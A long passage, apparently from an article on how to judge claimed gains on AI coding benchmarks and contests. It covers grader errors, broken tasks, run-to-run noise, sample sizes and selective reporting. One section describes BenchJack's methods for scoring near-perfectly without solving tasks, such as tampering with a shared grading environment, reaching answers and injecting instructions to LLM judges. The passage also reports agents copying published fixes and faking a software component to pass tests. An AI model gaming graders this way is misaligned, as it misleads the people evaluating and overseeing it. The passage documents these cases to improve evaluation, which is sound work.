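SWE-bench Verified also passes wrong work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for code that the original tests did not reach. They also generated plausible but wrong fixes and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing fixes from the top 30 entries. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

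If the stronger tests are always right and the old tests never fail correct work, the leading entry made 311 correct fixes and 189 wrong ones. The old tests would then have passed 83 of the 189 wrong fixes, making f about 44% for that entry.

That figure may be too high, because stronger tests can also reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to remove or revise new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the official fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites lower estimates from two other studies. In one study of three systems, 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong. In another study of 251 fixes, 12.75% were wrong but passed.

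The false passes and false fails partly cancel in the total, so a score of 79% may be roughly right even if the grader is wrong about many individual tasks. But they don't cancel equally for every entry. Under the stronger tests, the leading entry dropped to fifth place, so at least four others lost fewer points than it did. Entries therefore probably differ in how much wrong work they get past the tests, and this difference can produce a false gain.

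### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended, had similar problems. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) used an automatic filter to flag 286 of these tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

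OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a popular AI coding benchmark were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were too strict and others checked too little, while some task descriptions left out requirements and others were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

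These figures limit how much of the rise could have come from broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers rejected 34% of the tasks, so at least 23 points of the 57-point rise must have come from other tasks, though leaked answers could account for some of those.

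Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

| Main fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | False fails | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | False fails | 10 | 5 |
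| The grading program or test environment decides the result | False fails | 228 | 19 |
| The instructions give away the tests or solution | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the work | False passes | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Most of these faults cause correct work to fail. In one common fault, an agent had correctly edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the grading program could not apply its own changes and gave a fail. This happened in 44 runs by two models. Not every repaired task had been giving wrong results, though. Many of the changes to grading programs only limited them to running the relevant tests.

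Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that the automatic audits had flagged. If the instructions left out a requirement, the engineers added it, and they never changed a test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix, then wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests, which directly checked whether the tests would fail correct work.

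Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access after a model copied published fixes for 351 tasks that it passed. They now grade each solution in a clean copy of the project, not in the environment where the agent worked.

On the repaired benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and at least one system solved every task. Some of the high scores may reflect memory, since the official fixes are older than the models. But some tasks clearly became passable because of the repairs. In one task, the original instructions didn't say that a program should drop ".app" from a file name, and none of the original test setups passed. After the instructions were corrected, all five systems in the comparison passed. An organiser who repairs a grader during a contest therefore has to regrade the incumbent too, or gains from the repair will look like progress by the next entrant.

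### High scores without doing any tasks

Some graders will pass an entry that does no work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. It works out how a benchmark assigns scores, searches for flaws, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the normal way and can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

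In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for ten widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. BenchJack found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program.
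- An answer can contain instructions that sway the language model judging it.
- The grader matches text so loosely that it accepts wrong answers.
- The scoring rules have gaps, such as counting a crash as a success.
- The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions that the tasks don't require.

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%. In the formula, p was zero, so the whole score came from f. A few flaws produced most of the unearned score because each affected every task in a benchmark.

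Repairs had mixed results. After another coding agent patched the flaws, almost all the original tricks stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of tasks it could fake fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them, though a different attacker might still find tricks that BenchJack missed. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after one round. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices, like running the agent and the grader in the same place, which a small patch can't undo.

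The study proves that someone could have faked a high score on these benchmarks, but an investigator would need an entry's code or a record of its runs to show that its score was faked.

Dan and colleagues give some idea of how often agents cheat the grader in ordinary runs. When some agents couldn't download a software component, they made a fake one that passed under the old grading method. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did something like this on 3 of 642 tasks, which would have added at most half a percentage point to its score. Entrants in a paid contest have more reason to look for such tricks, and one that works on every task could win them the whole prize.

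### Invalid records in Parameter Golf

OpenAI found false gains, many of them probably honest mistakes, in its own contest, Parameter Golf. Entrants had to train a small language model to predict unseen text as well as possible. The model and its code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight graphics chips. The contest ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's official terms. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, most of whom used AI coding agents.

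The score was in bits per byte, and lower was better. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.22. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability q to the token that actually comes next, which adds −log₂ q bits to its total. The scoring is fair only if the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1. If they add up to S, the score is too low by log₂ S bits per token.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible tokens and a model has no information about the text. If it assigns every token an equal share of the probability, its loss is 10 bits per token. If it assigns every token a probability of 50%, its loss is only 1 bit per token, because its probabilities add up to 512 instead of 1.

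Several entries made a subtler form of this error. They used a table of phrases from the text already scored to predict what came next, but their probabilities did not add up to 1. Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, first reported a score of 0.27 and then, after a partial correction, 0.39. Another participant reran the entry with the probabilities properly scaled and got 1.51. Idan3011 withdrew it, putting the correct score at about 1.23 to 1.51. The original 0.27 had appeared to be a 78% improvement on OpenAI's starting model, but the corrected score was no better than that model's.

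Repeated runs would not have exposed the mistake. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported scores of 0.1003, 0.1002 and 0.1003 from three separate training runs. The same models scored about 1.13 without the phrase table and other additions. An OpenAI reviewer disallowed the entry because the table did not scale its probabilities correctly and used the token it was supposed to predict.

By then the idea had spread. OpenAI says that when an invalid submission scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. One entrant's code, written with an AI agent and dated 28 March, used RoyiRa's phrase table and labelled it "legal". In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio recalls that the organisers banned such tables on the evening of 27 March, hours after the entrant had published an article celebrating a score that relied on one. If organisers are slow to rule on a grader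 artefact, they may have to reject all the entries that build on it.

At times, hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, too many for people to read. OpenAI built a bot that flagged suspicious ones for human review. The company also reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that each had beaten the record when it was submitted. Reproduction catches invented and lucky scores, but reviewers still had to check how each entry calculated its score.

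### Testing the grader

The easiest check is to submit an entry that does nothing. According to the checklist from Wang and colleagues, the scoring has a gap if such an entry scores above zero on any task. Official solutions should also pass every task. SWE-Bench Pro V2 meets both conditions on all 642 tasks. In a contest like Parameter Golf, the equivalent entry is a model with no information about the text, whose loss should be at least 10 bits per token with a vocabulary of 1,024.

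A grader that rejects empty work may still accept work that is nearly right. To estimate f, the organiser can take correct solutions, break each one in a small way and count how many still pass. To estimate t, the organiser can ask people who haven't seen the official solution to write their own from the description. Both estimates are rough, because real entries will contain different mistakes from the planted ones.

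An organiser can also mark the winner and the incumbent with a second grader that has never given entrants scores. If a ten-point lead shrinks to two, most of the lead was probably specific to the first grader. Rankings can be sensitive to changes in grading. The talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that correcting the faults in SWE-bench Verified changed about 24% of the leaderboard's rankings. The second grader needs to be independent of the first, because two sets of tests based on the same official fix may reject the same valid alternatives.

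The most direct check is to have people review a random sample of passes without knowing which entry produced them. In the 500-task example, 25 of the incumbent's 250 passes are wrong, as are 75 of the new entry's 300. Reviewers who look at 100 passes from each should find about 10 and 25 wrong ones. Reducing each score by its share of wrong passes gives 45% for both entries (50% × 0.90 and 60% × 0.75), so the gain disappears. The standard error of the difference between the corrected scores is about three points, so a sample of this size can expose a false ten-point gain but is too small to confirm a real gain of one point.

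Reviewing passes will not find false fails, so the organiser should sample failures too. With estimates of both t and f, rearranging the formula gives the share of work that is really right:

p = (m − f)/(t − f).

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, and in one of their examples they need about 200 human-checked answers to get an estimate with a range of less than ten points. A contest organiser has to estimate t and f separately for each entry. Applying the incumbent's rates to the new entry in the example would give (0.60 − 0.10)/0.80 = 62.5%, turning a false gain of 10 points into one of 12.5. The new entry's own rates give (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%, the same as the incumbent.

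## How many tasks and runs one comparison needs

Even if the tasks are new, no answers have leaked and the grader makes no mistakes, a new entry that scores three points above the current best may be no better, because chance alone can move scores that far on a short test. The organiser needs to know how large a lead chance could produce, and how many tasks and runs would make that lead smaller than the gain in question.

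### The margin of error on one score

If an entry runs once on each of n tasks and passes a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the organiser repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true score. An entry that scores 60% on 500 tasks has an interval of roughly 56% to 64%. With the same score on 50 tasks, the interval is roughly 46% to 74%, so the score is a very imprecise measure of how good the entry is.

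### Why reruns can't replace tasks

Running each task more times reduces the variation between runs of the same task (the within-task variance), but not the variation from the choice of tasks (the between-task variance). In the first section's example, ten runs on each of the 100 tasks reduce the standard error from 5 points to 4.1, and no number of runs can bring it below 4. Using the same 1,000 attempts for one run on each of 1,000 tasks would reduce it to 1.6 points.

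An organiser with a fixed budget should use as many tasks as possible and add repeat runs only when no more tasks are available. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give an example with 400 attempts where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks.

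Treating every attempt as a separate task is an easy mistake. In the example with ten runs on 100 tasks, it gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 4.1. Miller warns against it because ten attempts at one task provide little information about any other task. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in one of their formulas, but not in their analysis of the two variances.

Reruns alone are enough if the claim is only about the tasks in the test. Wang gives the example of important open problems, where people care about those particular problems, not similar ones. A claim such as "better at software engineering" is about tasks outside the test, so supporting it requires testing more tasks.

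### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the most thorough measurement of how much coding benchmark scores vary between repeated runs, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in total.

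The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B, the model that Affine-I outscored, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with one harness.

Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In two runs on the same Django bug, Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different search commands. In one run it found the right place and fixed the bug, while in the other it put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file.

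Those two runs were at temperature 0. Results can still vary at that setting, which in theory removes the randomness, because the servers that run models introduce small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at normal settings. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures, and one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when it was lowered.

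Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of each entry and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. These runs would show that one entry is better on the same 500 tasks, but not that it is better on new ones.

Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that run noise depends heavily on the model and the tasks:

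| Study | What it tested | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-4o on the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of AI assistants | About 70% of the variance in single attempts |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-5 on the same questions | About 37% of the variance |
| *EvoWeb* | Coding agents on 32 web applications, three runs each | Standard deviations of 0.4 to about 2.5 points |
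| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Seven models on 100 programming tasks, five runs each | Margins of ±0.4 to ±1.9 points |

*EvoWeb* (2026) points out that two of its models were only 0.1 points apart, far less than either model varied between runs. With three runs per model, its standard deviations are only rough estimates.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also estimated the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, much larger than the uncertainty from run noise. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7%, a gap that was not statistically significant even with five runs on every task.

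Published error bars don't always include both run noise and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ± 1.8 on 89 tasks. The benchmark requires at least five runs per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents. Wang criticises an earlier Terminal-Bench paper for calculating its confidence intervals from run noise alone. If the ±1.8 was calculated the same way, it covers only how much the score would vary if the model attempted these 89 tasks again. For new tasks of the same kind, the margin could be as large as ±7 points.

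Organisers can also reduce random variation between runs by adjusting the test environment. Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0, after changes to the time, memory and processing power allowed for each task.

### Comparing two entries on the same tasks

The simplest way to judge a gain is to combine the standard errors of the two scores:

√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports results for a model before and after further training. Most come from single runs, but the 60 passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1 stand for a published average of three runs:

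| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed before | Passed after | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 1 | 5 | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0 | 5 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 60 | 73 | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 439 | 474 | 4.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |

These intervals are very wide. The measured gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was almost 15 points, but the true gain could be under two points or over 26. On SWE-Bench Pro, even 731 tasks were too few to rule out a gain of zero.

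These intervals ignore the fact that both versions of the model took the same tasks. A paired comparison uses that information by looking only at tasks where one entry passed and the other failed. Give each task a value D:

- +1 if only the new entry passed
- −1 if only the incumbent passed
- 0 if both passed or both failed

Let q be the share of tasks on which the entries differ and d the true gain. The average of D is d. Since D² is 1 on a share q of the tasks and 0 on the rest, the variance of D is q − d². The standard error of the measured gain is therefore

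√((q − d²)/n).

For example, if the two versions of the model had different outcomes on 20% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the paired interval for the 4.8-point gain would be about 1.6 to 8.0 points. The same results would be good evidence of a real gain.

To plan a test, the organiser must choose two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, which means that a useless change appears to make a difference one time in 20, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gain four times in five. The first requires the measured gain to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So d must be at least 2.8 standard errors, and since 2.8² is 7.84,

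n ≈ 7.84 × (q − d²)/d².

With q = 0.2, detecting a five-point gain takes about 620 tasks and detecting a two-point gain takes about 3,900. If each entry were tested on a different set of tasks and scored around 60%, detecting a five-point gain would take about 1,500 tasks per entry.

The table shows how large a gain benchmarks of different sizes can detect with one run per task. The second column shows the smallest measured lead that is statistically significant when the entries differ on 20% of tasks. The other columns show how large the true gain must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

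| Tasks | Smallest significant lead, q = 0.2 | Detectable gain, q = 0.1 | Detectable gain, q = 0.2 | Detectable gain, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | none | 16.5 points | 20.2 points |
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 9 points | 9.0 points | 12.7 points | 15.6 points |
| 164 (HumanEval, a Python benchmark) | 7 points | 6.8 points | 9.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 4 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points | 6.8 points |
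| 1,300 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | 4.2 points |

The figures for small benchmarks are approximate. "None" means that 50 tasks are too few if the two entries differ on only about five of them (10%). Even a new entry that won all five could have done so by chance. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all five in 2 of 32 cases, or 6%.

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured q for real entries. Neighbours among the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified differed on a median of 61 of the 500 tasks, or 12%, but their scores were usually only one task apart. The paper used McNemar's test, a paired test of whether the tasks on which two entries differ split more unevenly than coin tosses would. To pass this test, the lead in tasks must exceed roughly 1.96 times the square root of the number of tasks on which the entries differ. For 61 tasks,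 the required lead is about 15 tasks, or three points.

None of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed this test. On the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 pairs did. The extra tasks helped, but neighbouring entries on that list were also much further apart, with a median gap of 42 tasks.

Removing the tasks that every leading entry passes would not help, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which both entries agree. Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 entries didn't all get the same result. Although the spread of scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, still none of the neighbouring pairs passed the paired test.

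A test that finds no significant difference between two entries doesn't show that they are equal. To show that, the organiser would have to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then use enough tasks to rule out anything larger.

### When extra runs help

With one run each, the entries may differ on a task because it suits one of them better or simply because one got lucky on that attempt. Extra runs reduce the second cause, and with K runs of each entry the sample size becomes

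n ≈ 7.84 × (ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K)/d²,

where ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the entries, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their run noise. In one of Miller's examples, 198 questions can detect a gain of 13.2 points with one run each and 7.5 points with ten. More runs would eventually bring this down to about 6.6 points, but no further.

Extra runs help most when the entries are similar, because mostly the same tasks are hard for them and ω² is small. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval's 164 tasks, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. When Wang compared two models started from the same checkpoint, the task-related error was about a sixth of the run noise. Averaging 36 runs of each would cut the total error to about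 a quarter of its single-run value.

Contest entries often build on the current winner, so they are likely to resemble it. Rerunning the same tasks is therefore a good way to check a small improvement, as long as the entrant has not tuned the entry to those tasks.

Some kinds of luck affect all of an entry's results at once, and a comparison across tasks will miss them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single runs of two identical systems and found a "significant" difference in up to 26% of the comparisons, when the rate should have been 5%. The systems were neural networks trained from different random starting points, and a lucky start can improve a network's answers to many questions. If a contest rewards a training method rather than a finished model, the organiser has to repeat the training too.

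A contest with only one task can make its comparisons more reliable only by adding runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical combination than between the averages of the six combinations. If an organiser had compared two agents using three runs of each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking them reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

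Even so, using separate data to pick the best of three valid programs reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. A sponsor who only wants a good program can therefore hold a useful contest with few runs, but the result will be weak evidence of which agent is better.

### Tasks from the same source

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks take several tasks from the same software project, text or template. An entry that solves one task from a project may be more likely to solve the others, so each extra task from that project adds less information than an independent task would.

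If each source supplies m tasks, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. If ρ is 0, the tasks are independent. If it is 1, a source with 20 tasks gives no more information than a single task.

Miller found that accounting for questions that share a source tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another, the standard error grew by only 10%.

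*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.037 between SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. Even with a correlation this small, 40 tasks taken from only two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

The full benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 projects. If each project supplied an equal share, about 42 tasks, the design effect would be about 2.5. For a claim about Python projects in general, the 500 tasks would give only as much information as about 200 independent ones. Some projects supply far more tasks than others, which lowers that effective number further. The loss may be smaller when comparing two entries, because a project that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The organiser should therefore calculate ρ from the differences between the two entries' results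 on each task.

Scores can vary much more when many tasks come from the same template. Qiu also tested a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. A contest that generates thousands of tasks from a few templates may therefore produce much less precise scores than the number of tasks suggests.

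Correcting for this afterwards is hard when the tasks come from only a few projects. A common method is to resample whole projects and see how much the score changes. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, intervals from this method contained the full-benchmark score only 53% of the time instead of 95%. With 40 tasks from one project, every resample was the same project, so the interval had no width and never contained the full-benchmark score. Qiu did much better by estimating the correlation from other entries' published results, and three earlier entries were usually enough.

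### Small samples and scores near zero

The usual interval also fails when an entry passes none or nearly all of the tasks. In the Terminal-Bench 4 results above, the model passed 0 of 66 tasks before the extra training, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail every task of this kind.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this and other methods on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true score 92.5% of the time. They did worse on smaller benchmarks. Resampling the tasks had similar problems.

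They recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which for a pass rate p on n tasks is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 0 passes in 66 tasks, it runs from 0% to 5.5%. For 20 passes in 20, it runs from about 84% to 100%.

The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S passes in n tasks, the true score follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 0 passes in 66 tasks, the upper end is 5.4%, almost the same as Wilson's.

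At 100 tasks, an interval that should miss the true value one time in 20 misses it about one time in 13. Bowyer and colleagues call this "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong, but they are right that the better methods are just as easy to use, so there is little reason to keep the usual one for small tests. For two entries on the same small set of tasks, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for pairing. When tasks came from shared sources, only a Bayesian model that included the sources gave reliable intervals at every size they tried. Miller's simpler formulas are adequate for benchmarks with many hundreds of independent tasks.

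### A verdict that changed after 300 turns

For example, an Affine participant's re-evaluation in August 2026 was too short. It compared three challengers with the reigning champion on recorded turns. A turn is one step of an agent's work, in which the agent writes some reasoning and then a command. Each turn's score depended on how well the reasoning helped to predict a larger model's command.

The participant calculated one challenger's result after about 300 turns and again after nearly 1,290. The last column is z, the difference divided by its standard error.

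| Turns | Challenger minus champion | Standard error | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | −0.0009 | 0.0021 | −0.0050 to 0.0032 | −0.42 |
| 1,288 | −0.0032 | 0.0011 | −0.0054 to −0.0010 | −2.81 |

After 300 turns, the challenger looked about as good as the champion. After the full test, it was clearly worse than the champion and the worst of the three challengers. The two results are consistent because the final difference lies well inside the interval from the 300-turn test. The shorter test could not distinguish a slightly better challenger from a clearly worse one.

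If the true deficit was the 0.0032 measured in the full test, 300 turns would have found a significant difference only about one time in three. The full test had just enough turns for the usual 80% power. If several turns came from the same task, the real standard errors would be larger than these.

The same challenger won 736 of the 1,288 turns but scored lower than the champion on average, because its losses were larger than its wins. Counting only wins would have made it look clearly better than the champion. When tasks have graded scores instead of passes and fails, the comparison must use the size of each difference.

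### Stopping a test early

Checking results during a test and stopping as soon as the challenger has a significant lead makes false gains more likely. A useless change has a 5% chance of appearing significant at a single check. If the organiser stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

The organiser can avoid this by fixing the number of tasks in advance. If the organiser needs to check early, a stricter threshold can keep the overall error rate at 5%. With five evenly spaced checks, the lead must exceed about 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, describes "anytime-valid" methods that allow a check after every result. These methods shorten the comparison most when one entry is much better and only a little when the two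 are close, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.

Bayesian methods are another option. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that their conclusions depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on why the test stopped. But this doesn't limit how often useless entries pass. If most submissions change nothing and the starting assumption is that a gain and a loss are equally likely, the method will accept too many useless ones. It can also go wrong if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence which tasks come next.

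Stopping early is safer if it is used only to reject weak entries. This can't increase the number of useless entries that pass, though it will occasionally reject a good one. An organiser could use 300 turns to remove clearly weak challengers and give the rest the full test. The Affine challenger would probably have passed the first stage and lost in the second, as intended.

### Testing many entries

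A 5% error rate per comparison is too high for a contest with many entries, because each entry is another chance for a lucky result. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of entries. With 100 entries, each comparison has to meet a 0.05% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

The table shows the threshold and the number of tasks needed to detect a five-point gain with 80% power, when the entries differ from the incumbent on 20% of tasks.

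| Entries compared with the incumbent | Required lead in standard errors | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 620 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1,050 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 1,480 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 1,900 |

A strict threshold is practical if the organiser plans for it, because a hundred times as many entries requires about 2.4 times as many tasks. For the 271 submissions to Affine, the same rule would require a lead of about 3.7 standard errors instead of three. For the three challengers in the re-evaluation, it would require 2.39 standard errors. The challenger with a z of −2.81 would still count as clearly worse than the champion, but the other two, at −2.07 and −2.37, would not.

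Strict thresholds also miss more real differences. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. At the ordinary 5% level, 194 pairs differed significantly, but only 41 did after the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's.

The organiser can correct only for the entries it knows about. If the tasks are public, an entrant may have tried a thousand versions privately and submitted the best one. To solve this, the organiser can choose one finalist, freeze it and compare it once with the incumbent on fresh tasks. Luck on the earlier tasks doesn't carry over to the fresh ones, however many versions the entrant tried, so the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors is enough.

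## Gains claimed on several benchmarks at once

A small lead that is unconvincing on one benchmark can become convincing if it recurs on others. If B benchmarks are independent, the combined z (the lead in standard errors) is the sum of their separate z values divided by √B. Eight leads of one standard error each therefore combine to 8/√8 = 2.8. That would be strong evidence, but the calculation requires the size and standard error of every result, including the losses.

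The Affine-I claim of 2026 shows what happens without them. TAO Daily compared the model with Qwen3-32B on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Affine-I | Qwen3-32B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 5.26% | 0.00% | 5.26 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 10.34% | 2.34% | 8.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5.62% | 3.37% | 2.25 |
| HumanEval | 82.32% | 81.71% | 0.61 |
| Tau2-Bench | 38.12% | 34.76% | 3.36 |
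| BrowseComp+ (web research questions) | 4.83% | 3.49% | 1.34 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | no score given | no score given | a loss |
| MCP Agent Bench (use of external tools) | no score given | no score given | a loss |

The article is promotional. It doesn't give the task counts, number of runs or evaluation harness, and it sets the two losses aside as "not yet suitable for strong leaderboard claims". Affine does not appear to have published the results itself, so there is no technical report to check them against.

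### Counting the wins

The simplest test of a set of wins is the sign test. If two systems are equally good and ties don't occur, each benchmark is a coin toss. The chance that the new system wins at least w of B benchmarks is the number of ways to get w or more heads, divided by 2^B. For eight benchmarks:

| Wins | Chance for an equal system |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 36.3% |
| 6 or more | 14.5% |
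| 7 or more | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% |

Winning six of eight benchmarks is weak evidence that a model is better. If two models were equally good, a given one would win at least six about one time in seven, and one or the other would do so 29% of the time.

Leaving out the two losses makes the result look convincing, because the probability of winning all six remaining benchmarks by chance is 1/64, or 1.6%. An organiser could fairly use that figure if they had decided to exclude BBH and MCP Agent Bench before anyone saw the scores, but TAO Daily doesn't say who judged them unsuitable, when, or why. Size is unlikely to be the reason if the testers ran the full sets, since MCP Agent Bench has 600 queries, more than twice as many tasks as Terminal-Bench 2 and HumanEval together.

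The sign test is safe but weak. An entry good enough to win each benchmark with probability 75% would still win at least seven of eight only 37% of the time. The test also counts a half-point lead on HumanEval the same as an eight-point lead on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### Ranking the gains

In 2006 the computer scientist Janez Demšar recommended tests that use more of this information, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. For two systems he favoured the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like this:

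1. Subtract one system's score from the other's on each benchmark.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring whether they are wins or losses, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the losses.
4. Count how many of the 2^B possible patterns of wins and losses would give a sum that small or smaller.

For Affine-I, the answer depends on the two scores that TAO Daily left out. If both losses were smaller than the 0.61-point lead on HumanEval, their ranks are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Only 5 of the 256 patterns give a sum of 3 or less, a chance of 2.0%. If both losses were larger than eight points, their ranks are 7 and 8, and the chance of a sum that low is 37%. So the published results could be fairly good evidence or almost none.

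The Wilcoxon test assumes that point gains on different benchmarks are comparable, but going from 2% to 10% may be a very different achievement from going from 74% to 82%.

When there are more than two entries, Demšar recommended the Friedman test. It ranks the entries on each benchmark, averages each entry's ranks, and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test shows which pairs differ. With k entries and B benchmarks, two average ranks must be at least

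q × √(k(k + 1)/(6B))

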